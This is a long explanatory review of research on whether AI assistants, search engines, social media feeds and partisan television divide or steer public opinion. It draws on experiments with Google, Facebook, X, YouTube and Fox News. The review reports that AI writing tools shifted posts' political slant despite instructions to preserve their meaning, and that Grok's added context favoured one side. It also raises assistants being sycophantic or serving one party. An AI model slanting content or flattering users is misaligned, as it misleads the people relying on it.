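People can encounter an AI assistant's slant without consulting it, because AI tools also rewrite and explain other people's posts. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models from five families draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the original meaning. The models still shifted the posts in consistent directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism. The shifts were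 largely similar across the families, so a mixture of tools would not cancel them out.

To work out what such edits could do to a whole network, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard mathematical model of how opinions spread. Each opinion is a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). In every round, people combine the opinion they started with and the opinions they see in others' posts:

new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion seen

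The number λ measures stubbornness. Because an AI tool has edited the posts, the opinion that readers see differs from the writer's own:

opinion seen = m × writer's opinion + (1 − m) × ν

Here ν is the position that the tool treats as neutral, and m is the weight that the writer's own opinion keeps.

Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, with λ = 0.2, m = 0.9 and ν = 0.8. The tool changes the first post from 0.50 to 0.53, a shift hardly anyone would notice. Readers move slightly towards 0.53, their next posts start from their new opinions, and the tool shifts those posts again. Opinion eventually settles at about 0.586, a total shift nearly three times the size of the first edit.

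The amplification depends on how easily people influence one another. With λ = 0.5, opinion in the same example settles at about 0.527, so the total shift is slightly smaller than a single edit. The simulations used the structure of real social networks, but nobody has yet observed such a shift in the opinions of real users.

If it did happen, everyone on a network would move in the same direction, as the convergence thesis predicts, but towards the tool's bias and not necessarily towards expert opinion. Different networks could also move apart. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the "Explain this post" feature on X, in which Grok adds context, and found that the context supported anti-abortion posts more often than posts in favour of abortion rights. They traced this to a single guideline from X. A rival platform with the opposite guideline could push its users the other way.

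### Why polls can't settle the question

In May 2026 the health research organisation KFF polled 2,480 US adults about vaccines. Among those who used AI for health advice at least weekly, 35 percent thought it probably or definitely true that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine has been proven to cause autism, compared with 20 percent of those who never used AI for health advice (KFF, 2026). The link between AI use and belief in vaccine myths remained after KFF controlled for age, race and ethnicity, education and partisanship.

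Chatbots are not necessarily spreading the myth, because people who already doubt vaccines may be more likely to consult them. According to KFF, 39 percent of adults who had no health provider they trusted believed the myth, compared with 24 percent of those who had one, and some adults without a trusted provider may turn to AI because they have nobody else to ask. People who frequently used social media for health advice were also more likely to believe it, and many of them may also use AI often.

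Such differences could hide an effect in the opposite direction. Suppose that 40 percent of weekly AI users would have believed the myth if chatbots had never existed, and that using chatbots led one in eight of those believers to reject it. The poll would still find that 35 percent of weekly users and 20 percent of non-users believed the myth. It would find the same if 20 percent of weekly users would have believed the myth without chatbots, and chatbots had raised that share to 35 percent.

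Tests of the chatbots make the second story less likely. Burn-Murdoch found that they almost never agreed with claims linking vaccines to autism. In the *AI Pandering* experiments, ChatGPT told nearly every simulated user, whatever the user's politics, that vaccines do not do more harm than good. Neither test covered what KFF's respondents had asked or read. Their conversations may have been longer and more one-sided, and people can read a sound answer without changing their minds.

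## Did search engines divide the public?

More than a decade ago, search engines raised much the same worry that AI assistants raise now. Researchers have since tested it by recording what real users saw and clicked, and by running experiments on what people believed after seeing search results. Google showed Republicans and Democrats fairly similar news, and most of the difference in what they read came from their own choices. Search results could still change people's minds, mainly on subjects where they had no firm view.

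### The filter bubble

In his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, the activist Eli Pariser warned that websites were learning what each user liked and hiding the rest. *You can't see what you can't see* (2019) reports that Google had introduced personalized results in 2005, based on signals such as a person's location and earlier clicks. If Pariser was right, a conservative and a liberal who typed the same words would get different results. Each click would narrow their later results further, and neither would know what was missing.

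Early measurements found modest personalization. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), which Hannak, Sapiezynski and colleagues first published in 2013, examined the results of 200 Google users and 100 Bing users. Personalization changed 11.7 percent of results on Google and 15.8 percent on Bing, or between one and two links on a page of ten. The share varied widely by query.

Those percentages don't show whether the links differed politically. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports that the most common form of personalization depends on location, so many of the differences may have reflected where users were rather than their politics. *How alt-tech users evaluate search engines* (Williams and Carley, 2025) notes that large audits in 2018 and 2019 found little bias in Google's results across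 political lines.

### What Google showed and what people chose

People can also end up with one-sided news through the sites and links they choose, which researchers often call an *echo chamber*. To distinguish this from a filter bubble, a study has to record both what the search engine displays and what the user does next. Robertson, Green and colleagues recorded both during the 2018 and 2020 US elections for *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), which *Nature* published in 2023 under a different title.

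Volunteers installed a browser extension that saved every page of Google results they saw. In 2020 it collected 227,659 pages from 459 people. The researchers also recorded which results people followed and which websites they visited, through Google or otherwise. They scored each news site from −1 (shared on Twitter only by Democrats) to +1 (shared only by Republicans). The table shows the gap between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat.

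| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News that Google showed | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Results that people followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All news sites that people visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

In 2020, the gap in what Google showed people was about as wide as that between The Washington Post and The New York Times, while the gap in what people visited was as wide as that between Fox News and Breitbart.

Some of the small gap in Google's results arose because people of different politics typed different queries. In 2020, strong Republicans saw slightly more right-leaning news than independents, but the difference was no longer significant once Robertson and colleagues accounted for the words in the queries. Even after the same adjustment, strong Republicans followed more right-leaning links than independents did. Strong Democrats showed no such difference in the links they followed, though they visited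 more left-leaning sites overall.

Unreliable news was rare in the results too. In 2020, 0.72 percent of result pages contained at least one link to an unreliable news site. Twelve percent of participants made 90 percent of the visits to such sites.

The study covered only desktop computers and the first page of results, and its participants had agreed to let researchers watch them browse. Because it scored whole sites, it would have missed a difference between two people who read opposing articles in the same newspaper. Despite these limits, it is strong evidence against the filter bubble as Pariser described it, at least on Google in those years.

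Google may even have brought partisans of different sides to the same news sites. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) placed participants on a political scale from 0 to 10 and measured how widely each news site's visitors were spread along it. The variance averaged 3.59 among visitors who came through Google Search and 2.92 among those who came by other routes.

### Differences between engines

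The closest precedent for disagreement among assistants is disagreement among search engines. Urman, Makhortykh and colleagues (2021), in *Where the Earth is flat and 9/11 is an inside job*, compared Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo, Yahoo and the Russian engine Yandex. Automated browsers in Ohio, California and London entered six queries, including "flat earth", "9/11" and "george soros", in March and again in May 2021. The browsers had no personal history, so any differences came from the engines. Two coders read the 375 different pages that appeared on the first page of results.

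Every engine except Google consistently returned pages that promoted conspiracy theories, although the share of such pages depended on the query. The pattern held in all three places and both months, so the difference between engines was stable, unlike much of the disagreement between AI models, which can disappear when someone repeats the question.

*Googling the Big Lie* (2024) found a similar difference in searches about claims that fraud had decided the 2020 US election. Google gave users more reliable news than Bing or DuckDuckGo did. Broad queries returned more pages supporting the fraud claims than ideologically loaded queries did, so people could come across such pages without looking for them. DuckDuckGo's results were a particular concern in the study because its users are arguably the least trusting of the political system, and so the most likely to believe the claims.

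Different search engines did not always provide independent results. *Novelty in news search* (2022) tracked how much new material appeared in news searches about the 2020 candidates. In searches from Oregon, Bing behaved like DuckDuckGo, which acknowledges a relationship with Bing, and Google behaved like Yahoo. Someone who checked Bing's results against DuckDuckGo's may therefore have learned less than they expected from a second search engine.

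Some people do choose a search engine for its politics. Williams and Carley collected 1,218 comments comparing at least three engines from "Politically Incorrect", a far-right board on 4chan. Of these, 322 ranked Yandex best, more than any other engine, while 298 ranked Google worst and 139 ranked it best. Some users treated links to fact-checkers as a sign of a bad engine. However, such comparisons appeared only about 15 times a month between 2018 and 2024, and the board is far from typical of the public.

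None of this shows that differences between engines changed what the public believed. The audits recorded search results and did not follow the people who read them. Google's dominance also limited any effect. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) puts Google's share of searches outside mainland China at about 92 percent. Among the Americans whom Robertson and colleagues tracked in 2020, Google's share was 70.5 percent.

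Search is a poor test of the fragmentation thesis because most people used the same engine whatever their politics, rather than dividing among several of similar size. ChatGPT is similarly dominant among assistants today. If it lost that position and users split among assistants along party lines, the history of search would offer little reassurance.

### Can the order of results change votes?

The best-known experiments on search and belief are in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (2015) by Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, who later led the study of Google users. Participants read short descriptions of the candidates in an election, said whom they would vote for, researched the candidates on a mock search engine and then said again whom they would vote for. Everyone could open the same web pages, and only the order differed. One group saw pages that favoured one candidate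 first, another saw pages that favoured the rival first, and a control group saw a mixture.

The largest American experiment divided 2,100 people into three groups of 700 and used the 2010 Australian election, about which they knew almost nothing. Epstein (2023) submitted the results to the US Senate with his testimony.

| Order of results | Chose Julia Gillard before | Chose Julia Gillard after | Change |
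|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured Gillard | 317 | 489 | +172 |
| Mixed | 333 | 377 | +44 |
| Favoured Tony Abbott | 316 | 228 | −88 |

Epstein and Robertson summarised the effect as "vote manipulation power", or VMP:

VMP = (x′ − x) / x

Here x is the number of people in the two biased groups who chose the candidate their search results favoured before searching, and x′ is the number who did so afterwards. Before the search, 317 people in the first group chose Gillard and 384 in the third chose Abbott, a total of 701. Afterwards the total was 489 + 472 = 961. VMP is the increase divided by the original total, 260 / 701, or 37.1 percent.

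In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig objects that this measure adds together the gains from favouring each candidate, although a real manipulator would favour only one. It also leaves out the control group, in which Gillard gained 44 votes without a biased order. Compared with that group, each biased order moved about 18 or 19 percent of participants towards its candidate, which is half the headline figure but still a large effect.

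The effect was much smaller among people who knew the candidates. During India's 2014 national election, Epstein and Robertson repeated the experiment with 2,150 undecided voters and measured a VMP of 10.6 percent. Zweig calculates that each candidate gained 2 to 4 percent of the voters in the group shown results favouring that candidate. The experiment had no control group, so some of that change may have come from reading about the candidates.

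The paper's abstract nevertheless says that biased rankings can shift undecided voters "by 20% or more". Zweig traces this figure to the Indian experiment, where VMP rises to 19.8 percent after leaving out the 56 people who moved away from the favoured candidate. Epstein and Robertson argue that a search company could learn to avoid showing biased results to such people. The higher figure of 80 percent comes from one subgroup, moderate Republicans in the American experiment. When researchers check many small subgroups, some will show extreme results by chance. Epstein's group still repeated the range of 20 to 80 percent in *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, published in 2025.

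Participants voted again straight after searching. Epstein and Robertson accept that the effect may not last, but they expect repeated exposure to strengthen it. Epstein and Li found similar shifts on three topics outside elections, where the number of people who chose the favoured view rose by 17.8 to 30.9 percent. They excluded anyone with strong opinions and collected the data for at least two of the topics in 2016. On artificial intelligence, the 25 percent increase was 31 more people out of 246.

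### Searching to check a false story

Teachers and fact-checkers often advise people to search for more information about a suspicious story. Aslett and colleagues tested this advice in five experiments. In the first, they showed Americans news articles less than 48 hours old and encouraged half of them to search online before judging each article. Six professional fact-checkers rated the same articles. Searching raised the share of people who believed a false or misleading article by 5.7 percentage points, from about 30 to 36 percent.

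The effect was similar in size when people judged the articles months later and when all the articles were about COVID-19. In the second experiment, people judged a false article, then searched and judged it again. After searching, 17.6 percent of those who had correctly called it false or misleading switched to "true", while only 5.8 percent of those who had wrongly believed it switched the other way.

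In the fifth experiment, the researchers recorded people's Google results. Searching increased belief in false articles by 10.7 points overall, but people who saw only highly reliable sources were no more likely to believe the articles than people who hadn't searched. The likely explanation is a *data void*, a subject or phrase for which a search engine finds little except unreliable pages. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches that included "famine" without "engineered" returned no unreliable news sites, while 63 percent of those with "engineered famine" returned at least one. The researchers didn't assign results at random, so the link between poor results and false belief may have other causes.

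Searching also increased belief in true articles, so it made people more trusting in general. In the fifth experiment, belief in true articles rose by 15 points, slightly more than belief in false ones. In the second, it rose by 2 points, compared with 7 for false articles. A much smaller study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, found that searching made 104 people less inclined to believe misleading videos, but they had rated the videos as not very credible to begin with.

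Data voids can divide people who use the same search engine, even when it doesn't personalize results. One person pastes in a false headline and finds pages that repeat it, while another describes the subject in ordinary words and finds reliable news. Aslett and colleagues found that people with lower digital literacy were more likely to paste in the headline or web address. People whose politics matched a false article's also tended to see more unreliable results, but that link was weak and not statistically significant.

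### How the wording of a query affects belief

People tend to use search terms that reflect what they already believe. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) found this across 21 studies with 9,906 participants. Someone who thinks caffeine is unhealthy is more likely to search for "caffeine health risks" than for "caffeine health benefits", and a search engine built to return relevant pages will mostly return pages about risks. Few participants said they were trying to confirm their views.

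To measure how this affects beliefs, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". Participants ran the query on Google in one set of studies and read an answer from ChatGPT (then using GPT-3.5) in another. The figures are the gaps between the two groups' beliefs afterwards, in standard deviations.

| Topic | Google | ChatGPT |
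|---|---|---|
| Future gas prices | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Future crime rates | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 1.39 | 0.50 |

ChatGPT's answers mentioned the opposing view, which may be why the gap on nuclear energy was smaller than with Google. But the wording still mattered on all three topics, and on crime it seems to have mattered more.

These figures overstate the effect on ordinary searches, because most people don't choose such one-sided words. When participants wrote their own queries on six set topics, 9 to 34 percent of the queries were one-sided. In a more realistic test about caffeine, a one-point difference in people's initial views predicted a difference of 0.64 points after they searched in their own words, and 0.55 points after they all used a balanced query. The balanced query therefore brought people only slightly closer together than their own searches did.

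Doing a second search didn't help, but changing the tool did. Leung and Urminsky built two chatbots on ChatGPT, one told to give the most relevant answer and the other told to cover several perspectives. They asked 793 people to each use one of them to find out how age affects mental ability. Those who got the broader answers ended up with a more positive view of ageing, and the two groups rated their answers equally useful and relevant. Developers can therefore change beliefs by changing how broad the answers are, though the study doesn't show which group's view was more accurate.

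Leung and Urminsky expect the benefit to be smaller on politically polarised subjects, where people resist changing their minds. They also warn that a broader answer can expose people to misinformation they wouldn't otherwise have seen.

### From a page of links to a single answer

On Google, strong partisans differed more in the results they followed than in the results they were shown. An assistant removes much of that choice by reading the sources and writing one answer, so Republicans and Democrats who ask the same assistant the same question may read more similar material than they would after choosing links from the same Google page.

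That is only an inference, and it depends on their using the same assistant. A reader who sees ten links may notice that one source contradicts another, but if an assistant relies on a poor source and presents only its claims, the reader may see no sign of a dispute. The finding that Google rarely divided its users can't be applied directly to assistants that write different answers.

The effect of wording carries over to AI assistants, since Leung and Urminsky observed it with both Google and ChatGPT. Data voids probably do too, because assistants that search the web depend on the pages they find. An assistant can reduce both problems by rewriting the user's query before it searches. Leung and Urminsky saw Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing change "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons". But Bing didn't do this consistently, and in a test on caffeine the direction of the query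 still affected people's beliefs.

Findings about search rankings are harder to apply to AI models. A written answer has no list of links to reorder, although the points it puts first might have a similar influence. The percentages from the ranking experiments do not measure the size of that influence.

There is little evidence about how AI summaries in search results affect beliefs. The closest evidence comes from *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, a 2022 study that predates Google's AI summaries. It showed 421 people search results biased toward one political candidate, and half of the people also saw an answer box at the top of the page. The number of people supporting that candidate rose by 48.7 percent with the box and 44.1 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. But people who saw the box opened 21 percent fewer results, an average of 3.35 instead of 4.25.

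If AI summaries have the same effect, people will compare fewer sources and be less likely to come across a correction to any error or slant in the summary. Differences between summaries would then matter more than differences between lists of links have. People may not learn less overall, though, since those who researched political topics with a chatbot gained as much knowledge as those who searched the web.

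## Did recommendation feeds and partisan channels divide the public?

Search engines usually show people political results because they typed a political query. Social media feeds and television channels show them politics without a query, and critics have blamed both for dividing Americans. The evidence against partisan television is stronger. The arrival of Fox News raised the Republican vote, and when researchers paid Fox viewers to watch CNN, some of the viewers' factual beliefs changed. Experiments on social media have usually changed what people saw much more than what they thought, although X's algorithm moved some users' opinions to the right.

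### Three kinds of division

Researchers use "polarisation" for several things, so two studies can reach opposite results without contradicting each other. *Ideological polarisation* is the movement of opinions towards opposite extremes, for example on gun control. *Affective polarisation* is dislike of the other party and its supporters. Surveys usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). *Factual disagreement* means people hold different beliefs about what is true, such as whether fraud decided an election.

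Factual disagreement is the greatest threat to shared public understanding. Most of the experiments below mainly measure opinions and dislike, and only a few measure what people know.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

For three months around the 2020 US presidential election, academics worked with researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to change the feeds of consenting users. Meta could not block publication, but it was closely involved in shaping the research questions and methods, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*.

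Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. Users with this feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more untrustworthy content. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil language, and more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Even so, their issue polarisation, affective polarisation and political knowledge did not change significantly. A related experiment that reduced reshared posts had no effect on political attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

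*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a third experiment, this one directly about echo chambers. The researchers first measured what American adults saw on Facebook. The median user got 50.4 percent of posts from friends, pages and groups on the user's own side of politics and 14.7 percent from the other side. About one user in five got more than three-quarters of their posts from their own side.

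Nyhan and colleagues then pushed like-minded sources down the feeds of about half of 23,377 participants. Posts from those sources fell to 36.2 percent of the feed, compared with 53.7 percent in the control group. They were replaced more by posts from politically neutral sources than by posts from the other side. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of attitudes and beliefs, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

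One likely reason is that the change removed very little political material. The average person in the control group saw 267 posts a day, but only about 7 percent of what the median Facebook user saw was political. That would be about 18 political posts, roughly ten of them from like-minded sources, so cutting those by a third would remove only three or four a day. (The estimate is rough, because it combines averages for participants with medians for all users.)

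Facebook can still add to what people know. In *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024) had people deactivate their accounts during France's 2022 presidential election, and the participants' political knowledge fell.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

After the 2020 election, Facebook was running with 63 temporary "break-glass" changes that Meta had introduced to limit false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object that these measures changed the feed that Guess and colleagues used for comparison. They estimate that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24 percent during that period. Readers of the study by Guess and colleagues could therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's usual algorithm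 protects people from misinformation.

Guess and colleagues replied that their paper had acknowledged that its results applied only to the algorithm in use at the time, and that their overall conclusions stood. Meta said it had been open about the measures. But Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, said the researchers had not discussed the measures widely, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*.

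The objection weakens the finding about misinformation but probably does not reverse it. Guess and colleagues found 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures reduced untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed by 24 percent throughout the experiment, that feed would still have contained about 22 percent less than the chronological one without them (1 − 0.591 / 0.76). This is only a rough check because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

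The measures are a more serious problem for the finding about attitudes, because if they made the algorithmic feed less divisive than usual, a comparison with a chronological feed could miss harm that the ordinary algorithm does. The echo-chamber experiment is less vulnerable, because both of its groups used a feed that Meta had altered this way. Neither experiment tested Facebook as it works today, since the company changed its ranking in 2021 to show less political news, as *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) notes.

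### What X's algorithm did to political views

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found a political effect that the Meta experiments could not have detected. X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, the researchers, working independently of X, paid active US users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, and 4,965 completed the study. Some had previously used the chronological feed and others the algorithmic one, so the experiment separately measured the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

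The table compares people who switched feeds with people who stayed on the same one. The differences are in percentage points, and none in the last column is statistically significant.

| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
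| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching on X's algorithm moved a combined index of views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It did not change affective polarisation or the party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that party identity may take much longer to shift than the several weeks the experiment lasted.

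The accounts people follow may explain why switching the algorithm off didn't reverse its effect. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed contained 58 percent fewer posts from news organisations and 27 percent more from political activists. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would also appear in a chronological feed, and people who switched it off mostly kept following the same accounts. Removing Facebook's algorithm in 2020 may have had no effect for the same reason, because users had already spent years adding friends and pages.

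One weakness of the comparison is that people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the survey did not measure, and may react differently to the algorithm. They were also a minority, and the main result is based on about 1,200 of them.

Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, while Democrats' views hardly moved, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. If the pattern is real, the algorithm widened a political gap by showing both sides more conservative posts, which only one side found persuasive. An assistant that gives everyone the same slanted answer could have the same effect.

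X's algorithm leaned right before Elon Musk bought the company. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) describes an experiment in which Twitter kept nearly two million accounts on a chronological feed. Twitter found that its algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues ran 323 automated accounts on TikTok. Those trained on Republican videos received about 11.5 percent more content from their own side than those trained on Democratic videos. Both studies measured what the platforms displayed, so they don't show whether it affected users' views.

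### Hostile posts and dislike of the other party

Affective polarisation responds to changes in the feed when researchers target hostile posts directly. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X. A browser extension intercepted each person's feed, and a language model scored the political posts for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post with at least four.

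The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, with no changes for the first three. After that, some participants saw 91 percent fewer flagged posts than their control group and ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party. Others saw more of these posts and became 2.5 degrees colder. Each change is about as large as the average shift among Americans over three years or slightly more. The posts also made people angrier and sadder while they scrolled, but that effect was gone by the final survey.

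A larger experiment found a smaller effect over six months. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative algorithms on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit during and after the 2024 election campaign. On average, the algorithms narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and their warmth towards the other party by 1.5 degrees.

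One of the five added posts from 95 credible news outlets of varied politics, until news made up as much as 15 percent of a feed. People who received it came to dislike the other party less, but they did not score significantly higher on news knowledge. A change that improves relations between parties may therefore not increase the number of facts they share.

### YouTube's recommendations

Critics have accused YouTube of leading viewers to ever more extreme videos. This is hard to test, because people who watch extreme videos might have looked for them anyway. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used automated accounts to separate the effect of recommendations from viewers' own preferences.

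They took the viewing histories of 125 real users, most of whom had watched a lot of far-right material. For each user, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real user had chosen. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules, such as always taking the top suggestion. The researchers calculated

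user's preference = partisanship of the user's videos − partisanship of the recommended videos

A positive result means that users chose videos more partisan than the recommendations would have given them. The result was positive for all three rules and larger for users who had watched more far-right videos. YouTube's recommendations therefore seem to have had a moderating effect on what the most partisan viewers watched.

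In a second test, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially for bots with a longer history.

The subtraction counts everything in a user's history as preference, although earlier recommendations may have helped form that preference, as they seem to have done on X. The results also come from YouTube after it changed its algorithm in 2019, so they can't show whether the earlier version radicalised anyone.

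Testing whether slanted recommendations persuade people requires human participants rather than bots. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies with 8,883 people on an imitation of YouTube. In three of the studies, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four suggestions. For some people, three of the four suggestions took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for the rest the suggestions were evenly divided.

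The slanted suggestions changed what people watched. Compared with people of the same ideology who had balanced suggestions, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Opinions hardly changed, and the few significant effects were 0.03 to 0.05 points on a scale from 0 to 1, all in one study. The fourth study gave some people a sequence of increasingly extreme videos and also found no substantial effect on attitudes.

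The first video had more influence than the later suggestions. Moderates assigned a liberal video first ended up with different opinions from moderates assigned a conservative one. People watched for only 23 minutes on average, so the study can't rule out an effect from months of slanted suggestions.

### Partisan television

Cable news channels are more like competing AI assistants than social media feeds are, because each channel shows all its viewers the same thing and viewers choose among channels. The best evidence about the channels' influence on votes comes from accidental differences in cable distribution.

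Fox News launched in October 1996, and local cable companies added it at different times. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) compared voting in more than 9,000 towns, some of which had the channel by 2000. Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican share of the vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox than in towns without it. The difference was small, but George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that the channel persuaded between 3 and 28 percent of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican, depending on how they counted its audience.

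*Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) used another source of chance variation, Fox News's channel number on each cable system. People watch a channel more when its number is low, and the numbers had little to do with local politics. Watching Fox News for an extra two and a half minutes a week raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 percentage points among people whom the channel number had led to watch. The study's model of viewing and voting implies that the channel's effect on elections grew greatly between 2000 and 2008, as its audience grew.

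The best evidence on what viewers believe about the facts, rather than how they vote, comes from an experiment that David Broockman and Joshua Kalla report in *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025). They recruited 763 regular Fox viewers and, in September 2020, paid about 40 percent of them 15 dollars an hour to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week. They used quizzes to check that the paid viewers were watching.

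CNN reported at length on COVID-19, while Fox gave more time to violence at protests. By the end of the month, the people who had watched CNN were 5 percentage points more likely than the others to believe that COVID-19 can have long-term effects, and 6 points more likely to believe that other countries had controlled it better. They also showed more support for postal voting. Two months later, most had gone back to their old viewing habits and the differences had largely disappeared.

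A month of different coverage changed some of these committed viewers' factual beliefs, even in the middle of an election campaign. This result supports the fragmentation thesis more directly than any of the social media experiments. It also shows how channels can divide people by leaving out stories that the other side's viewers hear about every day, even if everything they broadcast is true. Two AI assistants could divide their users in the same way if both gave accurate answers but included different facts.

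How well this precedent applies to assistants depends on whether they acquire partisan audiences. Fox has a large, mostly conservative audience, but ChatGPT's dominance leaves little room for another assistant to have a similar audience today. Researchers could run an equivalent of Broockman and Kalla's experiment by paying regular Grok users to ask ChatGPT or Claude their political questions for a month, then testing what they know.

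### What short experiments can miss

A three-month experiment that finds no effect can't rule out a slow one. According to Stray and colleagues, the gap between Americans' warmth towards their own party and towards the other has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year. If social media had caused all of that growth, three months would add only 0.15 degrees. In the experiment on hostile posts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 2.1-degree effect ran from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so a study of that size could not distinguish a change of 0.15 degrees from zero. The echo-chamber experiment on Facebook could detect much smaller changes in affective polarisation, down to 0.019 standard deviations. But if one standard deviation is 30 degrees, that is still nearly 0.6 degrees, or about a year's growth. ABS-CBN News' *Facebook's algorithm doesn't alter people's beliefs* reports that the Meta researchers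 accept that their changes may not have lasted long enough.

Multiplying a small effect by the number of years people spend on a platform would be equally wrong. Effects can fade, as they did among the Fox viewers, and someone who has already heard an argument many times may not change their views any further when they hear it again.

Experiments on individuals also miss anything that affects everybody. Suppose an algorithm promotes angry posts, and politicians and journalists respond by writing angrier ones. People with the algorithmic feed and people with a chronological feed will both read them, so comparing the two groups will show little difference even if the algorithm has made the whole platform more hostile. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about the study by Guess and colleagues.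 In the paper's own experiment, people felt worse about the other side after reading tweets selected by Twitter's engagement algorithm than after reading tweets from a chronological feed.

Nyhan and colleagues reduced people's exposure to like-minded content rather than increasing it, because an increase could have harmed participants. They acknowledge that increasing exposure might raise polarisation more than reducing exposure lowers it.

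The cable studies avoid some of these problems because they compare whole communities over several years. Their results therefore include the effects of what viewers told their neighbours and of the habits viewers formed. That may be one reason they found effects on votes. Comparable evidence about assistants would require a similar natural experiment, such as a phone company making one assistant the default in some regions and another elsewhere.

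### How assistants compare with feeds and channels

| | Social media feed | Partisan channel | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the content | An algorithm, from other people's posts | Editors | A model, under its company's instructions and often with web search |
| Whether the user asked | Usually not | Chose the channel, but not the stories | Usually asked a specific question |
| What the business rewards | Time and engagement | A loyal audience | Subscriptions and continued use, sometimes advertising |
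| Whether friends see the same thing | Some of the same posts, in a different mixture | Yes, if they watch the same channel | Often similar answers, but in private |

The company behind an assistant controls its answers much as editors control a channel, whereas a feed's algorithm is limited to what other people post. The company can also correct a slant quickly. On X, the algorithm's influence seems to have persisted through the accounts that people had begun to follow, but most assistants have no list of followed accounts. The nearest equivalent is a stored memory of the user. If that memory includes someone's political views, the assistant's answers could keep leaning that way for a while after the company changes the model, much as YouTube's homepage kept suggesting far-right videos to bots that had stopped watching them.

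Few people ask AI assistants about politics, which limits the reach of a slanted assistant. Those who do ask are probably more attentive than someone scrolling through hundreds of posts, so the weak effects found in feed experiments may understate a slanted answer's effect on them. In the experiment that imitated YouTube, the required first video mattered more than the mix of recommendations that followed.

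Commercial incentives could push assistants either way. A feed earns money from attention, which can favour divisive posts, but not always, since the alternative algorithms that Stray and colleagues tested slightly increased the time people spent on X. An assistant's maker has commercial reasons to make it accurate, as Dan Williams describes, but can also gain from sycophancy. Fox prospered by serving one side, and an assistant company with no hope of overtaking ChatGPT among the general public might make the same choice.

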